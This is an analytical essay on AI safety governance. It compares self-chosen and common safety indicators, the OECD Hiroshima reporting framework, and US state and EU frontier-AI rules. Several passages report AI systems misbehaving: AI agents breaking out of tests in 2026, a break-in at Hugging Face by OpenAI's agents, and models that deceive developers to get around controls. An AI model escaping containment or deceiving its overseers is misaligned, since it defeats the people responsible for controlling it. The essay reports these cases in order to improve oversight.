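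The revision made some things easier to check. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones, so it is easy to see whether one is late. It also publishes a list of safety goals, though it grades its own progress on them and calls them non-binding. Outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances, but METR reviewed part of the first one anyway. Overall, Anthropic replaced a strong promise that was hard to assess with weaker ones that are easier to assess. An indicator that counted only verifiable commitments would record this as an improvement.

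xAI's change is harder to defend. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyber attacks. The final framework of August 2025 no longer had them. A draft isn't a promise, so xAI didn't strictly break one, but anyone who had planned to measure xAI by those thresholds lost the measure a month after the company would have failed it.

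To detect such changes, an assessor has to keep every version of the framework and score the company twice, once against the version in force when it made the promise and once against the current one. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing its old versions and, for most updates, a copy with the changes marked. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, which makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether the company had learned something or lowered its standards.

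### Choosing the best three of ten

A company that measures many things and publishes only some of them can mislead readers even if every figure it publishes is accurate. Suppose it tracks ten safety indicators, each scored from 0 to 100, and the scores are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. All ten scores will average about 50. If the company publishes only its three best scores, those will average about 82.

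To see why, imagine the ten scores as points on a line from 0 to 100. They divide the line into eleven gaps, which on average are equal, at about 9.1 points each. The best score is on average one gap below 100, at 90.9, the second-best is at 81.8 and the third-best at 72.7. The mean of the three is 81.8. In general, a company that publishes its best *k* of *n* indicators will show an average of

100 × (2*n* − *k* + 1) / (2*n* + 2).

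If the company published its best five of ten scores, its published average would be about 73, and if it published only its best score, 91. A rival with a true average of 65 that published all ten of its scores would look worse than this company, which has a true average of 50 but published only its best three.

The company reported three good scores and left out seven that average only about 36. Readers can guess that something is wrong only if they know that there were ten. A company that chooses its own indicators should therefore at least say how many it tracks and what they are.

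Real scores are unlikely to be independent. A company with a competent safety team will probably do fairly well on most indicators, which brings its scores closer together, so choosing the best three of ten helps it less. The figure of 82 is therefore an illustration, and there is no direct evidence of how far AI companies select their indicators in this way.

The timing of the choice also matters. If the company had picked its three indicators before it knew any of the scores, they would have averaged 50, the same as all ten. Committing to the indicators in advance is therefore a good but partial remedy, because a company usually has some idea of its strengths before it measures anything. It would also have to keep the same indicators every year. A company that picks its best three again each year can keep reporting about 82 even if its practices never improve.

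### Three arguments for letting companies choose

Supporters of letting companies choose their own indicators can argue that this lets the indicators fit the company, leaves room to learn and persuades more companies to take part. Each argument depends on a factual claim that the record of the Seoul commitments can help test.

Companies sometimes have good reason to choose indicators that fit their business. Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices, and questions about weapons research may be of little use there. But if fit explained most of the differences, similar companies would choose similar indicators. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell powerful general-purpose models that write code, yet in December 2025 OpenAI had two cyber thresholds and Anthropic had none. Anthropic said that more research was needed and that such capabilities might also help defenders. Cohere left out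 the risk that models might replicate themselves because it considered the research immature. These reasons are opinions about the evidence and would apply equally to any other company. Most companies explain their omissions poorly, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on the criterion for justifying which risks they exclude. A company whose business makes an indicator irrelevant could say so in a sentence, which would let it skip that indicator without letting it choose all the others freely.

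The argument about learning has better support. Nobody had written a framework of this kind before September 2023, and Anthropic argues that governance of such a young field should be "iterative". OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed its first policy with broadly similar ones within months. Anthropic also learned that its biological threshold was ambiguous. If a regulator had imposed that threshold on every company in 2023, they would all have run into the same ambiguity, and changing it might have taken longer.

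But the industry can learn only if companies also adopt what works elsewhere, and they have done this poorly. On governance, a framework that combined the best of what the twelve companies had written would score 75%, while the median company scores 20%. Anthropic is the only one that describes a dedicated risk executive in any detail, and seven of the twelve score zero on internal audit. Neither a risk executive nor an internal audit requires a scientific breakthrough. Companies have clearly experimented, but they seem to have copied the general idea of a framework much more readily than its most demanding parts. Competitive pressure may partly explain this.

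Twenty companies signed commitments that let them set their own thresholds. Some might have refused if someone else had set the thresholds, but nobody knows how many, because no one offered them that option. Even with this freedom, eight of the twenty did not publish a framework for severe risks, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign at all. Common questions do not seem to deter everyone, since the Hiroshima reporting framework, which uses them, drew 19 initial responses.

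## Common questions with free answers: the Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework lies between the self-chosen indicators of the Seoul commitments and indicators set entirely by someone else. Participants all get the same questions and decide for themselves what to say. The OECD, which runs the framework for the G7, opened the first version of the questionnaire in February 2025 and a second, with far more tick boxes, in May 2026.

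### How the first version worked

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover identifying risks, managing them, publishing information about AI systems, governance and incidents, marking AI-generated content, safety research, and using AI for the public good. Only one question has fixed answers, a yes or no on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Participants answer the rest in free text of any length.

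Some answer boxes cover several questions. One combines risk metrics, channels for reporting incidents, and rewards for people who disclose flaws. A company with good metrics and no rewards could write a page about its metrics, and a reader might not notice the missing rewards.

According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, participants must answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of their knowledge, and report again within 12 months. OECD staff check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered everything and that its links work. They don't check whether the answers are true, so each report is only the organisation's own statement, the weakest kind of evidence. The OECD may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted differently from what it reported, but someone else would probably have to find the discrepancy.

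### How many reports there are

Sources give different numbers of reports, mostly because they stopped counting at different times.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 19 | The first reports, from February to April 2025 |
| 20 | The reports in the OECD's own analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | The reports submitted by late November 2025, which the Brookings study covers |
| 25 | All reports from 2025, including one from Infosys on 29 December |
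| 35 | Reports published in 2026, as of 30 November |

According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page, all 25 first-round reports were analysed in 2025, but the abstract of that analysis gives the number of organisations as 20. These are not the same group as the 20 organisations from ten countries that tested a draft in summer 2024, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

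### What the Brookings study found

The most detailed study of comparability is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two research organisations in Washington. The researchers reviewed the 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed the framework or worked for AI companies or civil society groups. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the answers don't represent any wider population, and the reports are better evidence of whether readers can compare companies.

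The reports range from 9 to 60 pages. In the list in Bogen and colleagues' appendix, the median is 17.5 pages, and Anthropic's report is 10 pages, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60. Length is a poor guide to what an organisation does about safety. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea wrote 14 pages, more than Anthropic. TELUS Digital wrote the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

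The reports also differ in scope. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also documented particular models, and one focused on a model. Eight wrote mainly as AI developers and six as deployers, organisations that put AI systems to use. The other ten mixed the two or took another approach. If one company describes its general testing policy and another describes the tests on its newest model, the two answers do not meet the condition of equal scope, even if both are accurate.

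Few reports included figures that help readers judge whether a practice works. Organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Most also did not distinguish current practices from planned or pilot ones. A sentence such as "our approach includes independent review of high-risk models" could refer to twenty completed reviews, one pilot or a plan for next year.

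The questions are part of the problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that many amount to "Does your organisation do X?", which a company can answer with a general yes. On privacy, for instance, companies tended to say they had policies without explaining how they remove personal details from training data. The OECD also designed the framework to document practices, not to evaluate how well they work.

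The study also found that some of the largest developers, though under intense public scrutiny and with plenty of staff to write a report, gave less detail than smaller organisations and relied on links to their own documents. The study includes a disclosure that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one author has since moved to Amazon's cloud business. These ties would be a bigger concern if the study had praised the companies' reports.

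### OpenAI and Anthropic on the same question

Question 1c asks how an organisation tests whether a model or system is fit to move beyond the development stage. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered it on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the question in about 300 words. OpenAI describes human and automated red-teaming and gives one detailed example. Before launching GPT-4o, it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. They had access to versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also names the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research as outside testers.

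The answer in Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is a single sentence referring readers to the section on risk assessments in the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 36 refer to the Hub, some with a few added details.

Based on their public documents, Wang and colleagues credited both OpenAI and Anthropic with red-teaming for every danger on the White House list. The difference in the companies' Hiroshima reports mainly reflects where each put the information, and doesn't show that OpenAI tests its models more thoroughly. Following Anthropic's link only partly solves the problem of the missing information, because the company can update the page at any time. A reader who opens it in 2026 may see a description of tests that Anthropic didn't run in 2025.

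OpenAI's longer answer is more useful, but it doesn't establish much about fitness for release either. The numbers of testers, languages and countries measure effort. They don't show how many serious problems the testers found, how many OpenAI fixed before the launch, or what result would have stopped the launch. OpenAI explains in its answer to a different question that a model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, so a reader who looked only at question 1c would miss that rule.

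Both companies answered yes to the one question with fixed answers, which makes their answers easy to compare but doesn't distinguish the companies. A more informative question would need to specify what is measured and in what unit, for example, "How many days did outside testers have with your most capable model before its release?"

### The OECD's analysis

The OECD's own study concentrated on common practices. In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, Perset and Fialho Esposito (2025) call their findings from 20 organisations "preliminary insights". The OECD (2025) went further in the accompanying press release, announcing that leading developers were "taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The OECD did not verify the answers, so the reports can show only that developers say they are taking such steps.

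Some of the practices are too general to distinguish strong participants from weak ones. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, found that every participant claimed to manage risk with several layers of protection, including multinational companies, tiny advisory firms and a school.

The OECD found that companies selling to consumers often publish documentation about their models, while those selling to other businesses often share it privately with clients. A business supplier with a thin public report may therefore have given its clients detailed documentation. The OECD also found that only a few major technology companies led the adoption of tools for verifying AI-generated content, whereas watermarking was the best-scoring commitment among the White House signatories. Both results can be right, since the White House signatories are large AI companies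 and the Hiroshima group is much more varied.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, attributes part of the wide variation in the OECD's results to the unstructured questionnaire. The demand for more uniform questions came from participants as well as from outsiders who wanted to compare companies. Participants asked for drop-down menus, clearer guidance and separate modules for different kinds of organisation.

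### The Tokyo interviews and the objection to scoring

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) draws on interviews with staff from 11 of the first 19 participating organisations about why they had taken part. The researchers, from three Japanese universities, spoke to seven Japanese and four American companies for 30 to 45 minutes each, mostly with the people who had drafted the answers. The eight organisations they could not interview included Anthropic and several of the smallest participants, so the findings mostly reflect large companies.

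The interviewees were writing for five audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and their own employees. This explains much of the variation in detail. An engineer deciding whether to buy a company's software wants test procedures, whereas a student considering a job there may want a plain account of its values. Several interviewees didn't know whether to describe one model or the whole company, or which of their roles to write about. Words such as "safety" and "quality" also meant slightly different things in different reports.

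Many companies found preparing a report just as valuable as publishing it, because it helped legal, technical and management staff clarify who was responsible for what. This could improve safety even if outsiders find the reports hard to compare, which is a reasonable argument for keeping the framework.

At a meeting in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some participants strongly objected. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part, and that readers should treat a report as "credit for transparency efforts". Slides by the University of Tokyo (2025) advise auditors, rating agencies and journalists not to rank participants without considering their business models.

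The objection is persuasive against a single ranking of all the organizations that report. Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy with fewer than ten staff, used its report to describe the advice it gives clients. Marking it down for saying little about training frontier models would be absurd. But the objection is much weaker against comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build similar models and compete for the same customers. The OECD also states that comparability is one of the framework's purposes, so it can't reasonably treat every comparison as misuse.

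Scores may deter companies from participating, as the objectors predict, though companies that expect a low score have an obvious reason to say so. A lack of comparison could also deter companies. Bogen and colleagues argue that a company with unusually good practices gains little reputation from reporting if readers can't tell its report from a mediocre one. No one has tested either claim by running the framework with and without scores.

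### Flexible questions or uniform ones

Supporters of flexible questions can point to the range of organisations that took part. A questionnaire written only for developers of frontier models would have made little sense to a telecommunications company or a school. According to Ema and colleagues, the broad definition of "advanced AI systems" also meant the questions could cover newer technology, such as AI agents, without being revised.

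However, flexibility creates difficulties for participants as well as readers. Someone at each company has to decide what to include, how to measure it and how much to reveal. Bogen and colleagues heard from stakeholders that this work could deter companies from reporting, and small firms may have nobody with the time or knowledge to do it. Uniform questions could therefore lead some organisations to participate and deter others.

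Much of the conflict disappears if organizations with the same role answer the same questions. Two developers can share a question about model weights that a consultancy doesn't need to answer. Bogen and colleagues recommend separating questions by role in this way, mixing fixed and open questions, asking for more numbers, and clearly labeling any part of a report that an outsider has audited.

### What version 2.0 changed

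The OECD (2026) launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* in Paris on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The stated aims were a simpler form, especially for small businesses, and questions that fit each participant's role. Participants first identify themselves as model developers, application developers, deployers or something else, and can choose more than one. Each question has labels showing which roles it is recommended for. Many questions have a list of practices to tick and a box for explanation.

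| Fault in the first version | Change in version 2.0 | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear which role to write about | Participants select their roles; questions carry role labels | A company with several roles can still mix them in one answer |
| Vague descriptions of practices | Lists of specific practices to tick | A tick doesn't show how often or how well |
| Few figures | Fields for the tools and metrics in use | The fields don't require a result |
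| Plans mixed with current practice | Instructions limit the tools and metrics fields to those "currently in use" | The lists of practices have no separate answer for plans |
| No check on content | None | The OECD still doesn't verify answers |

The tick boxes are an improvement for anyone studying the industry as a whole. The list on identifying risks, for example, names 17 practices, with separate boxes for internal red-teaming and red-teaming by independent outsiders. A researcher can count how many model developers report independent red-teaming without interpreting dozens of essays.

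Comparing two companies is harder. The question about secure testing, for example, lists 15 measures, including network isolation and restrictions on internet access, which are highly relevant after AI agents broke out of tests in 2026. But participants tick whatever applies to "any AI technologies that your organization develops or deploys". A company that restricts internet access in nine of its ten test environments can truthfully tick the box, even if an agent escapes from the tenth. An empty box doesn't prove that a measure is missing either, because a participant may describe its approach in its own words instead.

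The new metrics fields have a similar weakness. They connect to the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, so participants can refer to a shared description of a metric, which should reduce confusion about names. But the section on evaluating risks doesn't require companies to give test results. A company can write that it uses MASK, the test of whether models lie under pressure, without revealing whether its model lied in 2% or 49% of cases.

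Some of the new open questions are better than the old ones. Participants now have to describe who can approve a release, what evidence that person needs and which safeguards must be in place. Question 1c in the first version left all of this to the company. Another new question asks all participants about thresholds for severe risk. Each can explain in its own words the thresholds it has chosen, as under the Seoul commitments, or describe its general policies if it has none.

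Changing the form also makes it harder to track a company over time. If a company wrote a paragraph about testing in 2025 and ticked twelve boxes in 2026, the difference may be due entirely to the new questionnaire. Keeping the new questions stable for several years would help, perhaps with a separate module for new technology, as Bogen and colleagues suggest.

### The reports filed in 2026

On 30 November 2026, the OECD's list of reports included 31 that it had published together on 2 October and four from November. Participants had to submit their reports by 1 September to be included in the OECD's next review. The list gives publication dates and quarters but not submission dates, so it doesn't show how many of the 31 met the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported again, and Cohere reported for the first time.

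More than 50 organisations had pledged by the launch in May to complete the new questionnaire, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those without one. Amazon's previous report, dated 31 October 2025, was by then more than a year old, which is a ground for delisting under the OECD's published rules. The organisations that have not yet reported can still keep their pledges, because the OECD accepts reports at any time and the pledges had an encouraged date but no binding deadline.

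The total nevertheless rose from 25 reports in 2025 to 35 in 2026, so the more structured form didn't lead to widespread withdrawal. It may not have caused the increase, though. Ten of the newcomers are French, and the OECD launched the new version in Paris during France's presidency of the G7, when French organisations had particular encouragement to join. About two-thirds of the organisations that reported in 2025 did so again.

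The OECD's website still describes the review of these reports as upcoming. It could be much more precise than the last review if the OECD publishes separate counts for model developers, application developers and deployers. A finding that "60% of participants use independent red-teamers" would mean little if the other 40% were mostly companies that don't build models.

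## Indicators set for everyone

Participants in the Hiroshima framework all answer the same questions, but the OECD accepts almost any answer. A stricter scheme would also fix what counts as an answer, so that every company reports the same quantity in the same unit. The case for such a scheme rests on four claims:

1. A promise is informative about a company's conduct only if outsiders can find out whether the company kept it.
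2. Judging between companies means comparing them.
3. Comparing them requires a common measure.
4. Companies that choose their own indicators won't arrive at a common measure.

If all four hold, somebody other than the companies has to set at least the indicators that outsiders use for comparison.

### How well the four claims hold up

The claim about promises is nearly right, since a promise that nobody outside a company can check doesn't help outsiders learn what the company does. It may still do some good inside the company, because an engineer who wants to delay a release can quote it in a meeting. Outsiders' need to check promises is a reason to use verifiable indicators, but it doesn't by itself justify common ones, because "An outside team tried to steal our weights this year and failed" is verifiable even if only one company reports it.

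The comparison argument for common indicators applies only when someone has to judge between companies, as when a hospital chooses between two suppliers or a regulator decides where to send its ten inspectors. Many decisions don't require this. For example, a government deciding whether one model is too dangerous to release needs a safety limit rather than a ranking of companies.

Comparing companies requires a common measure, but the companies don't have to provide it. Wang and colleagues, Stelling and colleagues, and the Future of Life Institute each scored companies on a single scale without anyone's permission. They lacked information, so a low score in their studies often means that the company disclosed little. If companies had to disclose the same basic facts, such as how long outsiders tested each model, researchers could build several scales and debate how much weight to give each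 fact. A mandate therefore doesn't need to include an official safety grade.

For now, AI companies seem unlikely to settle on a common safety measure if each is free to choose its own. Two and a half years after the Seoul commitments, the same model could still cross one company's cyber threshold and stay below another's. Companies do publish scores on many of the same capability benchmarks without any law requiring it, because high scores help sell their products. But companies that expect to come last on safety have no reason to make comparison easy. This could change if large customers or insurers started to demand a particular safety figure.

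The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) similarly finds that not all developers give consistent and sufficient information, and that "[m]andatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" are therefore necessary. OpenAI, itself a developer, has also argued that voluntary promises aren't enough. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks the US Congress for required evaluations and common audit standards. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks, so it is partly arguing for fewer rules.

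### What existing rules fix

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to comply with duties that companies have under the EU's AI Act whether they sign or not. The table covers the code's chapter on safety and security, which the European Commission says applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

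| Rule | Who must report | On what | In whose terms | Checked by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Developers of the most advanced models that sign the code | Safety framework; a report on each model before release; serious incidents | The company sets and justifies its own risk levels; the code lists some risks that all must assess | The EU's AI Office, which sees the unredacted framework |
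| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Safety framework on ten topics; a report on each new model; risks from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | The company's own thresholds and tests; the state defines a critical incident | State officials review incident reports; no required audit |
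| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours | As in California, though a new state office can write rules | The new office, in the Department of Financial Services; no required audit |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, with summaries in machine-readable form | As in California | An independent auditor every year; the attorney general can seek penalties |

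The number of operations roughly measures how much computing went into a model. Developers that train a model this large but earn less must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents.

All three states make reporting compulsory but let companies choose most of the indicators. The list of topics in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* includes the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and the other two states copied the phrase. New York's standardised disclosures are therefore standardised only by topic. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's commentary, describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical. Their wording differs slightly, since New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic,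 while California asks how it "approaches" them. A strict regulator could treat that difference as significant.

The same is true of the reports on new models. Their most comparable fields are the release date, supported languages and kinds of output, none of which has much to do with safety. On outside testing, a company has to summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It could comply by naming its testers or by giving the hours they spent. A machine-readable format, as in Illinois, saves researchers some copying but doesn't make those two answers comparable.

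These laws do make a company's own statements, normally the weakest kind of evidence, more credible, because a lie can lead to a penalty. All three states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks, unless the statements were made reasonably and in good faith.

Illinois goes furthest in requiring outside checks. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor sees unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other. The company pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, penalties can reach $1 million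 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The auditor still checks the company against thresholds the company wrote, so a company with a limit as weak as xAI's on dishonesty could easily pass. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's proposal, adds that such an audit doesn't test whether the company's public report is complete or its redactions are justified. Illinois partly avoids this problem because its audit also covers the rules on reports and redactions.

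The EU code specifies more of the procedure. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories must review their frameworks at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and record any cases in which they didn't follow them. Each new version of a framework needs a changelog that explains the changes. Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached so far. Outsiders with access to the framework can check this estimate later. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the chapter containing these rules sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". Each company still decides what risk is acceptable, but it must justify that decision and keep its framework "state-of-the-art". This last requirement gets stricter as the best companies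 improve, but it won't require much in areas where every company is weak. A separate chapter of the code has a standard form with set fields, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists its subjects as things like licences, technical specifications and datasets.

### An official count that could miss the Hugging Face break-in

The critical safety incident is the closest thing in the American laws to a mandated outcome indicator, but its definition is narrow. Under the New York and Illinois texts, the theft of a model's weights must be reported as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, no matter how capable the model is.

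The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a harder case. It caused no known injuries and fell far short of the laws' definition of a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The only other clause that might cover it concerns models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. The deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" and must not come from a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could dispute whether the break-in qualifies, so one of the most important AI safety incidents of 2026 might not belong in the official count. The EU code looks broader. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, gives a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

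The American counts won't help anyone compare companies either, because incident reports are exempt from public-records requests and the states will publish only anonymised, aggregated information. California's first aggregated report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

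### Tests that expire

Legislators left so much open partly because measurement is immature. Khan says there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. She says the same of cyber attacks and weapons, even though companies have run tests in these areas for years. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and, four years later, still had not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

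A test that works can also stop working within months. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) gives the best score as about 5% when the set came out in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026. The test changed somewhat between the two scores. The original had 50 problems, while Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) is a corrected set of 43, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a perfect model would have scored 58%, so most of the rise has to be real.

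If a regulator had adopted this test as a common measure in July 2025, it would have been nearly useless at first, because even the best model scored close to zero, and nearly useless again by September 2026, because the leading model had no room left to improve. Laws take longer than that to put into practice. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 and the audits begin in January 2028, about 18 months later, so a test named in the Act could have stopped being useful before the audits began.

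This is a good reason not to write a particular test into law, but a weaker one against common indicators. "How many days did outside testers have with the model before its release?" will mean the same thing in 2028 as it does now. It is mainly tests of what models can do that expire, and for those a rule could fix three other things:

- The question, such as how much skilled effort it takes to get help with a biological weapon out of the model.
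- The procedure, including who does the testing, how long they have and how they score doubtful answers.
- The date by which a technical body must review the test and replace it if necessary, perhaps with an earlier review once any model scores above 90%.

Changing the test makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, so the old and new versions should run side by side for one round. Suppose company A scores 94% on the old test and 50% on its harder replacement in the same year, then 65% on the replacement a year later. Readers can see that A improved by 15 points on the new test. Without the overlap, they would see a fall from 94% to 65% and might conclude that A's safeguards had become much weaker.

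The technical body then has a lot of power, and most of the people who know how to design such tests work for the companies. Khan warns that "[a] neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." She would accept industry's advice but wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say. In the United States, an agency that changes a binding requirement has to consult the public and give reasons, which is sensible but slow. The agency would need to start work on the next test almost as soon as it had finished the last one.

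### Small companies, paperwork and reluctant signatories

A fixed list of indicators costs roughly the same to answer whatever a company earns, so it favours large firms. A basic audit at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, would cost 0.12% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 6% for a start-up with $10 million. The American laws address this with the revenue threshold, and the EU code allows simpler compliance for smaller companies. Khan, writing about OpenAI's proposal, which sets no threshold, worries that the audit would be a "tollbooth" for start-ups trying to join the leading companies. The states' threshold keeps the cost affordable, but it also exempts a company with an extremely capable model and few paying customers from most of the duties.

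Large firms can also influence which indicators are on the list. Amendments to the Illinois bill drew on recommendations and requests from Anthropic, among others, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. This isn't improper, and some of the changes clarified who may act as an auditor. But a rule-maker who hears only from leading firms will tend to ask for what those firms already measure. A short list limits the harm from this, as well as the cost.

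Another objection is that companies will comply on paper and change nothing. In the Illinois debate, a critic of the bill said he saw nothing in it to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. The engrossed text requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety, which should rule out most laypeople. TechNet, an industry group, continued to object that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would be one way to address this reasonable concern. However, the risk of paper compliance doesn't favour self-chosen indicators, because a company that writes its own test can pass on paper even more easily. Fixed measures do invite some kinds of gaming that self-chosen ones don't, and these depend on what a company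 stands to gain from a good score.

Demanding indicators might also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. The Hiroshima framework received more reports after it became more structured, but it still doesn't cover test results, so its growth is weak evidence of how companies would react to harder questions. The EU got round this problem by making it inconvenient not to sign its code. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, and CSET expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way.

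The objection that common indicators deter companies from joining still largely applies to a purely voluntary scheme such as the White House Accord. Lower participation may be acceptable, because comparable figures from six companies could be more useful than incomparable ones from twenty, provided that the six include the developers of the most capable models. If the most dangerous developer stays out, the figures will omit the company that most needs to be measured.

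### Common measures without a world authority

No international body can make every AI developer report the same figures, but common measures can still spread because legislators copy each other. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Later amendments brought it into line with California's law, and Illinois then adopted much of the same text. In July 2026, two members of Congress from opposing parties introduced a federal bill that provides for independent audits. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier AI framework in the same words as the New York and Illinois texts.

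States that copy another state's law can copy its weak wording along with its strong wording. Three state laws now refer to thresholds "used by" the developer, and if the first had used a better phrase, the other two might have copied that instead.

Governments can also agree on methods before they agree on rules. OpenAI suggests that the network of government AI safety institutes could develop shared ways to check whether developers have put agreed safeguards in place. It also proposes that US federal agencies stop using frontier systems that haven't had a recognised safety evaluation, which would also affect foreign developers that want government customers. Neither idea would have much effect on a developer that doesn't sell to these governments or want their approval. But a common measure can be useful without covering everyone, and some environmental treaties have headline indicators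 without a world authority behind them.

### A common measure that the public can't see

The US government has been working on a common test for frontier models, and press reports from August 2026 describe its criteria as secret. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the administration showed its testing framework to leading AI companies at the White House and did not plan to publish it. An order President Trump gave in June had already allowed the government to classify the benchmarking process and left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models it covers.

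The details are less certain because they come from unnamed sources. Developers can reportedly hand over a model for up to 30 days before its release. The scheme is for models that are closed (the developer keeps the weights to itself), "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security. According to someone familiar with the briefing, nobody had clearly defined the last two terms, so the unpublished criteria may not have been finished.

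Even a secret measure can be useful to the officials who apply it, because giving every model the same tests lets them compare models and warn other agencies about a dangerous one. The companies at the meeting also benefit, since they have some idea of what the government is looking for. Smaller developers and those that release their models' weights lack this information. Nolan found that some of them fear customers will prefer models that seem to have government approval, and it is hard to compete with those models without knowing what approval requires.

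The public gets very little information. If a company announced that the government had reviewed its model, customers would have no way to know whether the model did well, did badly or was barely examined. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, said, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work."

The government is justified in keeping its test questions secret, as other assessors are. But it could still publish its definition of a covered model, which models it has reviewed and when, and whether it found a serious problem, just as a driving examiner can publish the skills a learner needs without publishing the day's route.

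### An illustrative common core

The following six indicators illustrate what a small common core might look like. No government or company has adopted this list, and details such as the 90-day limit are arbitrary. Each company would report once a year on its flagship models, including any that it uses only internally, and could add any number of its own indicators.

| Indicator | Unit | Evidence | Main weakness |
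|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Working days that outside testers spent on each flagship before release or broad internal use | Access records, which the testers confirm | Ten careless days count for more than five good ones |
| Strength of safeguards | Median hours that experts need to get dangerous help from the model | An assessor's own test, the same for every company, with new tasks each year | Results depend on the experts' skill |
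| Security of weights | Months since an outside team last tried to steal them | The contract and the team's confirmation | The company can hire a weak team |
| Unauthorised actions | Incidents per million agent runs searched | Logs, plus reports from victims and testing partners | Companies that search carefully find more |
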